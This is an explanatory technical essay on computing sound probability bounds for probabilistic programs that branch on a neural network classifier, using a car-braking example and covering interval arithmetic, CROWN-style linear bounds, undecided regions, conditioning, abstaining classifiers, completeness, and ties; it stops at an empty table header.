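# Bounding the probability mass near classifier decision boundaries in programs that branch on a neural network

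## Programs that branch on a classifier's answer

A probabilistic program can draw random values. It may also condition on observations, giving more weight to runs that agree with some measured data. Together, all possible runs define a probability distribution over results, and an analysis usually aims to find the probability of some result of interest. Some of these programs use a neural network's output to choose their next step. This makes the analysis harder, because it may be impossible to tell which step the output selects over a whole region of inputs.

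Here is a small case, in which a car drives toward a stopped obstacle:

```
d = uniform(0, 60)         # distance to the obstacle, meters
v = uniform(0, 30)         # speed, meters per second
if network(d, v) == "obstacle":
    crash = v*v/16 > d     # brake at 8 m/s^2
else:
    crash = 2*v > d        # hold speed for two seconds
return crash
```

The first two lines draw a state at random. The network labels the state "obstacle" or "clear", and the car brakes or continues accordingly. The goal is to find the probability of a crash. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying neural controllers, uses the same ranges in an emergency-braking benchmark, but its controller takes generated images as input rather than the two numbers directly.

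The network in this program is a classifier, a function that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to each input. It does so by computing a number for each label, called the score, and returning the label with the highest score (the "argmax" of the scores). Only differences between scores matter for this, so it is convenient to work with the margin function g, the score of one class minus the best score of the others. With two classes,

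g(d, v) = score of "obstacle" − score of "clear".

The car brakes on inputs where g is positive and carries on where g is negative. The inputs where g is zero form the decision boundary.

Suppose the network has a single hidden neuron and scores "obstacle" as 2v + ReLU(20 − 2v) and "clear" as d + 10. ReLU(z), a common building block of neural networks, is the larger of z and 0. Up to 10 m/s, the margin is 10 − d, so the car brakes when the obstacle is less than 10 meters away. Above that speed, the distance at which it starts braking grows by two meters for each extra meter per second. This case is small enough to solve with calculus, which gives a crash probability of about 43.1%. The probability is that high because a uniform draw includes many states where a crash is unavoidable, such as 25 m/s with ten meters left. For networks of a useful size, nobody can write the boundary down like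 this. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, remark that its shape in the input space is often not computable.

### Sound bounds and estimates

The crash probability can be estimated by running the program many times. Ten thousand runs would give about 4,310 crashes, for an estimate of 43.1% with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 42.1% to 44.1%. About one in twenty intervals made this way misses the true value. More runs make the interval narrower, but no finite number of runs makes it certain to contain the true value.

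A sound bound is a lower or upper bound that is proven to hold, with no statistical exception. If an analysis derives 0.40 and 0.46 as sound bounds on the crash probability, the true value lies between them. The pair is a probability interval, and the difference between the bounds is its width. Sound intervals tend to take more computation than confidence intervals and to be wider. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, compute sound bounds for networks with random inputs. They distinguish their approach from "probably sound" methods, whose proofs are valid only with some preset probability.

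A guarantee proved as a theorem can still be statistical. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies automatic braking with a real object detector in a driving simulator, and proves that its model of the detector errs on the cautious side "with high probability". The model is built from data because there is no formula for weather and camera images that an analysis could bound. The toy program is easier to analyze because its random inputs have a known distribution and the network's weights are available.

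Sound bounds can also show that an estimate is wrong. Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, take a program about a lost pedestrian who walks random distances until reaching home, and ask where the walk began, given a step counter reading of 1.1 km. Two standard sampling methods gave clearly different answers, and the bounds were tight enough to rule one of them out.

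Sound verifiers prove properties of the network as a function on real numbers. A deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, where even the order of additions can change a result, so the proofs may not hold for it. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose deployed behavior differs from that of the real-valued function, and used them to fool every verifier they tested.

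Part of the interest in sound bounds comes from AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes pairing an AI system with a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification, and a verifier that could, for instance, give a sound upper bound on the probability of violating the specification. The paper considers probabilistic programs, including ones written by language models, a promising form for world models. It also allows specifications to use neural networks to represent concepts that are hard to define by hand. The verifier may well then have to bound the probability of harm in a program that branches on a classifier.

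### Bounding the margin over a box

A sound analysis works with boxes because it cannot test the infinitely many states (d, v) one at a time. A box is a product of intervals, one for each input or random draw. The analysis must find lower and upper bounds on g that hold everywhere in the box.

Take speeds from 5 to 15 and distances from 22 to 28. Interval arithmetic goes through the formula from the inside out and puts an interval in place of each quantity:

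- 2v lies in [10, 30], so the neuron's input 20 − 2v lies in [−10, 10].
- ReLU never decreases, so its endpoints are enough: the neuron's output lies in [0, 10].
- Adding 2v puts the score of "obstacle" in [10, 40].
- The score of "clear", d + 10, lies in [32, 38], so g lies in [10 − 38, 40 − 32] = [−28, 8].

The true range of g on this box is [−18, −2], so the network's label is "clear" throughout, but the computed bounds fail to show it. They are too loose because the 40 in the third step combines 2v = 30, which needs a speed of 15, with a neuron output of 10, which needs a speed of 5. Interval arithmetic does not track that both terms contain the same v. *ReluDiff* (2020), a paper on comparing two networks, gives a starker example: for x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts 2.1x − 2x in [−4.1, 4.1], when the true range is [−0.1, 0.1]. In a deep network, this happens again at every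 layer. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* that the resulting bounds are often uninformative.

Linear bound propagation preserves more of the relation between a neuron's input and output than interval arithmetic, which bounds the output only by two constants. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced the version known as CROWN, which bounds each neuron's output above and below by linear functions of its input. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the ReLU is linear on that range, so the bounds can match it exactly. If l < 0 < u, the tightest linear upper bound is the line through (l, 0) and (u, u), and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. The method then substitutes these bounds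 backward, layer by layer, until the network's output is bounded by linear functions of its inputs, and computes the extreme values of those functions over the input box.

In the example, l = −10 and u = 10, so ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 5, which equals 15 − v in terms of the speed v. Substituting this bound gives g ≤ 2v + (15 − v) − d − 10 = v + 5 − d. The two v terms partly cancel, which interval arithmetic could not achieve. The largest value of the bound over the box is 15 + 5 − 22 = −2, which is also the true maximum of g.

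The lower line depends on the choice of α. If the speeds stay the same but the distances range from 2 to 8 meters, the lower bound on g is −8 with α = 0 and 2 with α = 1, so only α = 1 lets us prove that the car always brakes. Le and colleagues describe two ways to choose α. An older method, DeepPoly, uses whichever of 0 and 1 leaves less area between the lines, and in this example the two tie. A later method, α-CROWN, adjusts α by gradient descent to improve the final bound, which in this example moves α to 1.

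With speeds from 5 to 15 throughout and α = 1, the margin has these ranges:

| Distances in the box (m) | True range of g | Interval arithmetic | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | 2 to 18 | −8 to 28 | 2 to 18 |
| 12 to 18 | −8 to 8 | −18 to 18 | −8 to 8 |
| 22 to 28 | −18 to −2 | −28 to 8 | −18 to −2 |

The linear bounds are perfect only because the network is tiny. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the remaining looseness to two sources. "Geometric loss" comes from enclosing the set of values that a layer can receive in a larger, simpler shape. "Functional loss" comes from restrictions on which linear bounds the method may use over that shape. By their analysis, α-CROWN has no functional loss at a given layer but may have a lot of geometric loss, because its enclosing shape is a box. A box around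 a ball in n dimensions reaches √n times as far from the center as the ball does, so for a layer of 100 neurons the difference can be a factor of ten.

### Decided and undecided boxes

Once the analysis has bounds on g, it can sort boxes into decided and undecided ones. A box is decided if its lower bound is above zero, so the label must be "obstacle" and only the braking branch matters, or if its upper bound is below zero, so the label must be "clear" and only the other branch matters. If the bounds include zero, the box is undecided and a sound analysis has to follow both branches, which widens the final probability interval. When the interval for a condition is too coarse to pick a branch, Beutner and colleagues' tool takes both and lets the weight of each be as low as zero, because that branch might never run.

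The undecided mass is the total probability of all undecided boxes. It is easy to compute when the draws are independent, since the probability of a box is then the product of the probabilities of its sides. For uniform draws, this is the box's share of the total area. For Gaussian draws, each side takes two evaluations of the normal cumulative distribution function. Li and colleagues' procedure starts from one box that holds nearly all the probability. It repeatedly splits the most probable undecided box and tests the pieces with CROWN until the undecided mass falls below a chosen threshold.

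The braking program's state space can be divided into 15 equal boxes, each spanning 10 m/s of speed and 12 meters of distance. Each box has probability 1/15. Interval arithmetic decides six of them, two as "obstacle" and four as "clear". The other nine, with 60% of the probability mass, remain undecided. Linear bounds leave seven undecided, or about 47% of the mass.

The decision boundary cuts through those seven boxes. Each contains states where the car brakes and states where it does not, so even the tightest bound on g over the whole box could not show that the car always brakes or never brakes there, and the box has to be made smaller. The boundary itself is a line with probability zero, but at this stage the analysis has to count the probability of the boxes around it.

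The two boxes that only interval arithmetic leaves undecided cover speeds up to 10 m/s and distances from 12 to 36 meters, where the label is always "clear". The neuron is in its linear range there, so linear bounds give the exact margin and settle both boxes without splitting.

Beutner and colleagues give one example where interval arithmetic alone leaves a branch unresolved and another where the program has a real decision boundary. In the first, a program draws one random number s and tests whether s − s ≤ 0. The answer is always yes, but for s in [a, b] interval arithmetic returns [a − b, b − a], which straddles zero on every box of positive width. In the second, the program draws two numbers separately and tests whether their difference is at most zero. The boundary is the diagonal of a square, and some boxes will straddle it however the analysis divides the square.

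The computed bounds alone do not show which of these has happened. A verifier of this kind returns "unknown" either way, even if the property holds on the entire box, so the undecided mass is at least the mass of the boxes that the true boundary cuts and may be much more. Because g is continuous, finding two points in a box with opposite labels proves that the boundary passes between them. Finding only one label does not prove that the boundary misses the box, however many points are tested. Li and colleagues still use such points to decide where to split. If a sample from an undecided box contains both labels, their method favors points with outputs near the boundary and fits the cuts to those. If it contains only one label, they assume only that the boundary might lie elsewhere.

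## How undecided regions widen a probability interval

The undecided mass limits how much a classifier can widen the final interval. The actual widening also depends on how differently the two branches behave.

Suppose an analysis has divided the inputs into boxes, and box i has probability m_i. On a decided box only one branch can run. If the event of interest, such as a crash, has a probability between l_i and u_i there, the box adds between m_i × l_i and m_i × u_i to the total. On an undecided box, an unknown share of the inputs takes one branch and the rest take the other. Whatever the share, the event's probability on the box is at least the smaller of the two branches' lower bounds (lo_i) and at most the larger of their upper bounds (hi_i). Adding up the lower ends and the upper ends separately and taking the difference gives

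width = sum over decided boxes of m_i (u_i − l_i) + sum over undecided boxes of m_i (hi_i − lo_i).

If the event has a known probability p in one branch and q in the other, the same for every input, the first sum vanishes and the formula becomes

width = undecided mass × |p − q|.

### A square cut into a hundred boxes

If x1 and x2 are drawn uniformly from [0, 1] and the margin is g = x1 + x2 − 1, the decision boundary is a diagonal of the unit square. A 10 by 10 grid divides the square into boxes of probability 0.01. The boundary crosses the interior of ten boxes and leaves 45 on each side. Of those 90, 18 touch the boundary at a corner, so their bounds on g include zero. A corner has zero probability, so the analysis can safely count these boxes as decided. The undecided mass is therefore 10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

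Now let the event have probability 0.9 where g is positive and 0.2 where it is negative. The bounds are

- lower: 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.515
- upper: 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.585

The true value is 0.55, and the width is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. A cruder analysis that allowed the event any probability from 0 to 1 on undecided boxes would get [0.495, 0.595]. If both branches gave the event a probability of 0.9, the formula would give a width of zero no matter how many boxes the boundary cut.

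In the braking program, the seven undecided boxes hold 47% of the probability. If the analysis assumes nothing about what happens there, the crash probability lies somewhere between 0.144 and 0.611. But at speeds up to 30 m/s, the car always stops in less distance than it would cover in two seconds at constant speed. Any state that ends in a crash with braking therefore also ends in one without it. The crash probability is thus lowest if the car brakes throughout the undecided boxes and highest if it never brakes there. Integrating the two crash conditions over those boxes narrows the interval to [0.324, 0.500], which contains the true value of 0.431. The interval's width is now 0.176, the probability of an undecided state in which braking determines whether the car crashes.

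The position of the cuts matters too. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri (2026), in *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)*, analyze systems whose next step depends on which of several random timers runs out first. They divide each timer's range into intervals. If the intervals drawn for two timers overlap, the order in which the timers run out is undecided, so the method computes a best and a worst case. One of their models leaves some choices open, so the probability of interest has a true minimum of 0.25 and maximum of 0.75. With intervals of probability 0.01 each, the method returned bounds of 0.245 and 0.755.

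They also found that shorter intervals can give a worse bound. Let timer x be uniform on [3, 4] and timer y uniform on [0, 4]. The probability that x runs out first is 1/8. Cutting y's range at 2 gives an upper bound of 1/2, but cutting it at 1 and 3 gives 3/4. Part of the loss comes from y's interval [1, 3] meeting x's range [3, 4] at a single point, which the method counts as an overlap. Cutting at 1.1 and 3.05 instead avoids this, but the bound is still 0.725, even though every piece of y's range is shorter than the pieces made by the cut at 2. Without that cut, values of y between 1.1 and 2, which were previously decided, share an interval with values above 3. Splitting existing boxes keeps the old cuts, so it cannot make a decided region undecided as long as the bounds on the pieces are at least as tight as those on the whole.

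### Interval traces and the rule for conditionals

Beutner and colleagues use such boxes to build a general method for probabilistic programs. A trace lists the random draws in one run, each uniform between 0 and 1, and determines everything the program does. An interval trace lists an interval for each draw instead. Running the program on it with interval arithmetic gives an interval for the result and another for the weight, the factor by which observations scale a run. The volume of an interval trace is the product of its intervals' lengths, which is also its probability.

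To bound the total weight of the runs that return a value in some set U, the method computes two sums:

- lower sum: volume × smallest weight, over the traces whose result interval lies entirely inside U
- upper sum: volume × largest weight, over the traces whose result interval overlaps U

The lower sum is sound if no two traces overlap except at their edges, since an overlap could count the same runs twice. The upper sum is sound if the traces together cover almost every run. For a single draw, the intervals [0, 0.6] and [0.3, 1] can be used for an upper bound because they cover every possible value, but not for a lower bound, because draws between 0.3 and 0.6 would be counted twice.

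A conditional in this language takes one branch if its guard (the number it tests) is at most zero and the other if it is positive. If the guard's interval [a, b] has b ≤ 0 or a > 0, execution continues down the corresponding branch. If a ≤ 0 < b, execution gets stuck. The trace then receives the result [−∞, ∞] and the weight [0, ∞], so it adds nothing to the lower sum and makes the upper sum infinite. On the square, ten stuck boxes would therefore make the upper bound infinite, and avoiding stuck boxes would take infinitely many ever smaller boxes along the diagonal. The theory allows infinitely many traces, and by its completeness theorem, suitable traces bring both sums as close to the true value as desired for programs that meet certain conditions.

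A computer can only handle a finite number of traces, so GuBPI, the tool that implements the method, follows both branches and multiplies the weight of each by [0, 1]. The upper bounds of the weights then add up. Beutner and colleagues give an example in which a program scores 50 in one branch and 100 in the other. GuBPI's rule produces [0, 150], although [50, 100] would also be sound. They describe a variant that leaves the weights unchanged and takes the minimum and maximum over the branches, which produces [50, 100]. This variant is harder to implement because the tool has to keep many results in memory instead of adding them up one at a time.

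The rules give these intervals on the square:

| Treatment of undecided boxes | Branches 0.9 and 0.2 (true value 0.55) | Both branches 0.9 (true value 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Range between the branches | [0.515, 0.585] | [0.9, 0.9] |
| Any probability from 0 to 1 | [0.495, 0.595] | [0.81, 0.91] |
| Follow both, add the largest weights | [0.495, 0.605] | [0.81, 0.99] |

The interval in the last row is wider than it would be if we assumed nothing about the undecided boxes, because its calculation can count the same draws once in each branch. The calculation also does not account for cases where the branches agree. GuBPI could give a narrower interval for this square, since it has a separate procedure for linear guards that directly computes the volume on each side of the boundary. But the margin of a neural network is usually not linear over the whole input space.

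Even the minimum and maximum can give too wide an interval if the analysis takes them after later random draws. Suppose the event depends on a further uniform draw t, and happens if t < 0.9 in one branch and if t > 0.8 in the other, which gives the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. For t between 0.8 and 0.9 the event happens in both branches, and for any other t it happens in exactly one. An analysis that takes the minimum and maximum separately for each small range of t therefore gets [0.1, 1] on an undecided box instead of [0.2, 0.9], and [0.505, 0.595] for the whole square. These intervals are wider than necessary because the program's branch depends only on x1 and x2, so it cannot vary with t. D'Argenio and colleagues describe the same loss in their method, which postpones the choice of a value until other draws are known, and compare it to guessing a coin toss after seeing the coin.

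### Repeated decisions

Suppose a controller makes k decisions with its network in one run, and the mass of runs in undecided boxes is at most u at each decision. By the union bound, the probability that a run enters an undecided box at least once is at most k × u. For 20 decisions with u = 0.01, this bound is 0.20. The probability would be 1 − 0.99^20, or about 0.18, if the decisions were independent, and could be as low as 0.01 if the same runs were undecided every time. At 100 decisions the union bound reaches 1 and gives no information, while independence would give 0.63.

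With this accounting, the analysis can stop following a run once it becomes undecided. It can assign each run to the first undecided box it meets and count the outcome from there on as anything from 0 to 1. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) treats loops in much the same way. It unrolls a loop a fixed number of times and adds all the probability still inside it, the "residual mass", to the upper bound of every event. This approach is simple and takes little computation, but it gives loose bounds.

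Following both branches gives tighter bounds but takes more computation. Each undecided step gives a box two successors, so 20 such steps can produce 2^20 paths, or just over a million. Beutner and colleagues report that even some loop-free programs have too many paths for GuBPI to list in reasonable time. Merging paths can reduce their number. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) joins sets of states until their number falls below a limit, but it only joins sets that have the same control command, so the limit cannot be smaller than the number of commands. Merging also loses precision, because a box around two separate sets contains states that belong to neither.

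*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) avoids tracking separate paths. For each box, which the paper calls a cell, the method stores an upper bound on the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state from there. A verifier first lists the actions the network might choose somewhere in the cell. For each action, the method averages the bounds of the next cells, weighted by the probability of each outcome, and it keeps the highest average. Repeating this over all cells gives the final bounds, and the amount of computation grows with the number of cells instead of the number of paths.

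A cell with only one possible action adds no error from the choice of action. If there are two, the bound uses the more dangerous one for the whole cell. For example, if one action carries a 2% risk and the other 30%, the cell's bound is 30% even if the network outputs the riskier action in only a thousandth of the cell. Katz and colleagues also assign each outcome to the most dangerous cell it could reach, so a cell's bound can be too high even if its action is certain. Both errors carry over into the bounds of earlier cells, so a few undecided cells near a hazard can raise the bounds far from it.

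### Conditioning

Without conditioning, undecided boxes never have to widen the interval by more than their own mass, since the analysis can always count the event's probability there as anything from 0 to 1. Conditioning removes that limit, because the probability of an event given an observation is a ratio:

P(event and observation) / P(observation).

If the observation is rare, the denominator is small and a small gap becomes a large one.

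Suppose the decided boxes contribute a probability of 0.010 to runs with both the event and the observation, and 0.005 to runs with the observation but without the event. The undecided mass is 0.01. The posterior (the probability after conditioning) is highest if all the undecided mass belongs to runs with both, which gives 0.020/0.025 = 0.8, and lowest if it all belongs to runs with the observation but without the event, which gives 0.010/0.025 = 0.4. The interval is therefore 40 percentage points wide, although only 1% of the probability mass is undecided.

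Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs*, prove a general formula of this kind for belief functions, which assign each event a lower bound on its probability. The lower conditional bound is

lower(event and obs) / [lower(event and obs) + upper(no event and obs)],

and the upper one has the same form with "lower" and "upper" exchanged. These are the tightest possible bounds given what the belief function says. Write a and b for the decided masses with and without the event, and u for the undecided mass. Then the posterior lies between a/(a + b + u) and (a + u)/(a + b + u), so its width is u/(a + b + u). To bring the width down to 0.01 with a + b at 0.015, the undecided mass would have to be about 0.00015.

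This formula includes only undecided mass that might satisfy the observation. If the analysis shows that the undecided boxes all contradict the observation, they are excluded and the posterior in the example is exactly 2/3. Showing that they all satisfy it does not narrow the interval, because both extremes are already calculated on that assumption.

Some methods bound the numerator and the denominator separately. *Static Posterior Inference of Bayesian Probabilistic Programming via Polynomial Solving* (2023) derives one interval for the unnormalized probability of an event and another for the normalizing constant, the total weight that divides it. In the example, these intervals would be [0.010, 0.020] and [0.015, 0.025], and dividing the largest numerator by the smallest denominator gives an upper bound of 1.33. This bound is sound but useless because it exceeds 1. The division counts the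 same undecided mass as satisfying the observation in the numerator and violating it in the denominator.

Zaiser and colleagues get a bound above 1 in the same way. In their example, someone throws a die until it shows a six and observes that every throw was even. The posterior probability of stopping after one throw is exactly 2/3. After three unrollings the residual mass is 1/9, and their formula bounds this probability within [1/2, 5/4]. Fagin and Halpern's formula lowers the upper end to 5/6 with no further unrolling.

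Conditioning can also turn an exact probability into an interval. In the three prisoners problem, which Fagin and Halpern use as a test, one of the prisoners a, b and c will be pardoned at random. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the jailer truthfully names b. If a is to be pardoned, the jailer could name either, and we don't know how he would choose. Before the answer, a's chance of a pardon is exactly 1/3. Afterwards it lies anywhere in [0, 1/2], and by symmetry the same holds if the jailer names c. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) discusses this effect as "dilation", in which the interval after conditioning contains the one before, whatever is observed. The jailer's free choice has the same effect as an undecided branch. An older updating rule by Arthur Dempster gives exactly 1/2 here, but Fagin and Halpern show that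 this amounts to assuming the jailer names b whenever he can. An analysis that settled its undecided boxes by a similar convention would report a narrow interval that might not contain the true value.

Many probabilistic programs condition softly, by multiplying a run's weight by the probability density of a measurement. A density can exceed 1. In the program about the lost pedestrian, the step counter's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 km, so its density peaks at about 4. An undecided mass of 0.01 could therefore add as much as 0.04 to the unnormalized total. Beutner and colleagues point out that if the weight has no upper limit, ignoring even a small set of paths can leave infinity as the only upper bound.

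### A third branch that abstains

The program could also do something else when the classifier is close to its boundary. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, train networks with an extra class that means "no prediction". They compute an upper bound K_i on how fast the score of each class i can change as the input moves. If j is the class with the highest score, the extra class gets the largest value of

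score_i + (K_i + K_j) × ε

among the other classes i. If class j still wins, no change of the input by ε or less can alter the original network's label. Every point within ε of the old boundary therefore gets the extra class. Building the network with ε/2 guarantees that no two inputs within ε of each other receive different ordinary labels, so a box less than ε across never contains both "obstacle" and "clear".

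It may still contain "obstacle" and "abstain". The old boundary is gone, but there are now two new ones, one on each side of the abstaining band. On the square, let the program abstain when g lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The ten boxes on the diagonal are now decided, since the program abstains throughout. Each new boundary cuts nine boxes, which raises the undecided mass from 0.10 to 0.18. If the event has probability r when the program abstains, the width is

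0.09 × |0.9 − r| + 0.09 × |r − 0.2|.

For any r between 0.2 and 0.9, this gives a width of 0.063, slightly less than the original 0.07 because each new boundary is shorter and cuts fewer boxes. With r = 0, the width is 0.099. So an abstaining branch that makes the event impossible widens the interval, though it may be excellent for safety. It also changes the program, and therefore the probability to be bounded.

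A fixed r cannot do much better, since its distances to 0.9 and to 0.2 always add up to at least 0.7. The abstaining behavior has to resemble each neighboring behavior near the boundary they share. If the event's probability rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.9 across the band, the width falls to about 0.01, provided the analysis integrates this rise exactly instead of just taking its range over each box. A car that brakes harder as the margin grows could come close to this. If abstaining simply means braking, the boundary between "obstacle" and "abstain" no longer affects what the program does, which leaves one boundary in a different place.

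A wide band can also include many ordinary inputs. On MNIST handwritten digits, with a large ε of 1.58, Leino and colleagues' network gave a correct and certified label for 63% of test images and abstained or was wrong on the rest. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) adapts the construction so that the network abstains only if it cannot certify a looser property. One such property allows the leading classes to change order as long as no other class can overtake them. This would suit a program that takes the same branch for several classes, since a boundary between two of those classes doesn't affect what the program does.

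The guarantee about neighboring inputs also depends on K_i being a true upper bound. Leino and colleagues compute it with the power method, an iterative approximation. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) point out in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that such approximations do not guarantee soundness, and show that earlier implementations of these certificates could be exploited in some circumstances. They wrote and formally verified a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs. An analysis can avoid relying on the certificate by treating the abstain score as one more network output and bounding it over each box like the others.

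## When refinement can remove the undecided mass, and when it cannot

Refinement splits an undecided box and bounds the margin again on the pieces. On the unit square with g = x1 + x2 − 1, refinement can make the undecided mass arbitrarily small. A square of side 1/2 fits below the diagonal, where g is negative, and touches the diagonal only at a corner. Two squares of side 1/4 fit into the gaps it leaves, then four of side 1/8, and so on. Each round fills half of what remains of the triangle, so after ten rounds the uncovered part has area 1/2048.

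An analysis is complete if enough refinement makes its probability interval as narrow as one likes. Whether it is complete depends on its bounds, how it splits, and how much probability lies where two classes tie exactly.

### GuBPI's theorem and its assumptions

By Beutner and colleagues' completeness theorem, there are, for any ε > 0, countably many interval traces whose lower and upper sums both lie within ε of the true weight. The theorem makes these assumptions:

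- The program terminates almost surely, meaning with probability 1.
- Each sampled value appears at most once in the guard of each conditional, at most once in each expression that sets a weight, and at most once in the result.
- The primitive functions (the operations built into the language) are boxwise continuous and interval separable.

The first assumption is needed because of the upper sum. A run that never ends adds nothing to the true weight, but the traces in the upper sum must cover it, and a trace on which the program does not finish gets the weight [0, ∞]. So a program that loops forever with probability 1/1000 has an infinite upper sum.

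A function is boxwise continuous if countably many boxes cover its inputs and it is continuous on each of them. It is interval separable if, for every interval [a, b], countably many boxes fill the set of inputs that it maps into [a, b], except for a set of measure zero. For example, the squares under the diagonal fill this set for x1 + x2 − 1 and the interval [−1, 0].

A function is separable if it is boxwise continuous and takes each single value only on a set of measure zero. Inside each box of continuity, the inputs whose values lie strictly between a and b form an open set, which countably many boxes can fill. The only other inputs mapped into the interval from a to b are those with a value of exactly a or b, and they have measure zero by assumption. The condition is not necessary, since ReLU is separable but takes the value 0 on all negative numbers. It is separable because the inputs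 that it maps into any given interval still form an interval.

The proof treats each path through the program separately. The runs on one path are those that satisfy a list of guard conditions, so by separability countably many boxes can fill them. Splitting the boxes further makes the weight continuous on each box and then nearly constant. The two sums are then essentially lower and upper Riemann sums, and they converge to the integral.

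Finitely many traces can bring the lower sum as close as desired to the true value, but they can't always do the same for the upper sum. Suppose a program draws s uniformly from [0, 1] and gives the run a weight of 1/√s, so that the total weight is 2. Any finite set of intervals covering [0, 1] includes one that reaches 0, where the weight is unbounded, so the upper sum is infinite. With the infinitely many intervals [1/2, 1], [1/4, 1/2], [1/8, 1/4] and so on, the upper sum is about 2.41, and splitting each interval brings it closer to 2.

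### Values that appear more than once

The second assumption allows a program to test s in a guard and use it again in both branches. Beutner and colleagues report that most examples they found in the literature satisfy this assumption, but a neural network written out as arithmetic does not. In the braking program, the margin 2v + ReLU(20 − 2v) − d − 10 contains v twice, and in a larger network every input feeds many neurons.

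The assumption excludes the earlier guard s − s ≤ 0, which interval arithmetic never decides because s is repeated and the true value is exactly at the threshold everywhere. Repetition loosens the bounds by an amount that shrinks with the box but never disappears completely, so the upper bound on s − s stays above 0. The guard s − s − 0.1 ≤ 0 also repeats s, but interval arithmetic on [a, b] gives it an upper bound of b − a − 0.1 and therefore decides every box of width 0.1 or less.

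The braking network shows the harmless case. At 5 m/s and a distance of 11 meters, the margin is −1. On a box that extends h in each direction from this state, the true range is [−1 − h, −1 + h], while interval arithmetic gives [−1 − 5h, −1 + 5h]. Interval arithmetic therefore proves that the margin is negative throughout the box once h is below 0.2, although the true range is already negative when h is below 1.

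Refinement can also fail to remove the undecided mass when two neurons compute the same score. For example, suppose both classes have the score ReLU(x), each from its own neuron, with x uniform on [0, 1]. For x between 0.4 and 0.6, interval arithmetic puts both scores in [0.4, 0.6] and their difference in [−0.2, 0.2]. A smaller box gives a narrower interval for the difference, but that interval still includes values on both sides of zero.

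One repair is to treat the whole network as a single primitive, as the call `network(d, v)` in the braking program suggests. The guard then uses each sampled value once. Beutner and colleagues' semantics assigns to a primitive its exact range over a box, so repeated use of a value inside the network loses no precision. A ReLU network also meets the other requirements. It is continuous, and it is linear on each of finitely many polytopes (regions with flat sides) that make up the input space. The inputs that it maps into [a, b] therefore also form polytopes, which boxes can fill up to a set of measure zero. The crash condition needs the same repair, with `v*v`, which uses v twice, replaced by a built-in squaring function that uses it once.

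The exact range of a large network is hard to compute, so practical tools use convergent bounds, meaning that the gap between the lower and upper bound shrinks to zero as the box shrinks to a point. In their preprint *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) prove that CROWN has this property and note that interval arithmetic does too.

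If splitting shrinks every undecided box to a point, convergent bounds eventually decide every input where the margin g is nonzero. For example, if g is 0.3 at some point, the bounds on a small enough box around it are close to 0.3 and exclude zero. Each round's undecided region lies inside the previous one, so the undecided mass converges to the mass of the inputs that are never decided, which is at most the probability that g = 0. If that probability is zero, the undecided mass tends to zero no matter how often the network reuses its inputs.

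Linear bounds are another fix, because they can cancel shared terms. ReLU is linear on any box with x ≥ 0, so both copies of ReLU(x) are exactly x, and their difference simplifies to 0 before the analysis inserts the range of x. The terms don't cancel completely if both scores are sigmoid(x), a smooth S-shaped function that is curved on every interval. The upper line for one copy then differs from the lower line for the other on every box, so the computed bounds on the difference include both positive and negative values however small the boxes become.

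### Ties with positive probability

The decision boundary is usually a thin set, such as a curve in the plane, but it can also contain a whole region. Suppose x is uniform on [0, 1], class A has the score ReLU(x − 0.5), and class B has the constant score 0. A wins when x is above 0.5, but both scores are zero for every other x, so the boundary has probability one half. Such ties aren't limited to contrived examples, because a network that applies ReLU to its final scores can give every class a score of exactly zero on the same region.

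On the box [0, 0.5] the computed bounds on g are [0, 0]. They are exact, yet they include zero, so by the test used so far the box is undecided, and splitting it only produces more boxes with the same bounds. The program itself has no such difficulty, because its code breaks ties in some fixed way. The analysis can use the same rule:

- If ties go to B, a box belongs to B when the upper bound is at most 0. The box [0, 0.5] is decided at once, and repeated halving leaves only a shrinking box just above 0.5.
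- If ties go to A, a box belongs to A when the lower bound is at least 0. That holds on all of [0, 1], so no splitting is necessary.

The tie-breaking rule helps only if the bounds reach exactly zero, and rounding can prevent this. To keep its bounds valid despite rounding errors, an analysis can lower every lower bound and raise every upper bound by a small amount η. The bounds on [0, 0.5] then become about [−η, η], and neither version of the test succeeds. Because η does not shrink with the box, half of the probability mass stays undecided however small the boxes are.

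If the event of interest has probability 0.9 in branch A and 0.2 in branch B, the probability interval converges to [0.55, 0.9]. The true probability is 0.55 if ties go to B and 0.9 if they go to A. Rounding only inexact results would preserve the zero in this example, but not a tie between scores computed with inexact sums.

The table lists the limit of the undecided mass under repeated halving. All inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and ties go to the branch for g ≤ 0. "Padded" means the analysis widens its bounds by η.

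| Margin | Interval arithmetic | Linear bounds | Linear bounds, padded |
|---|---|---|---|
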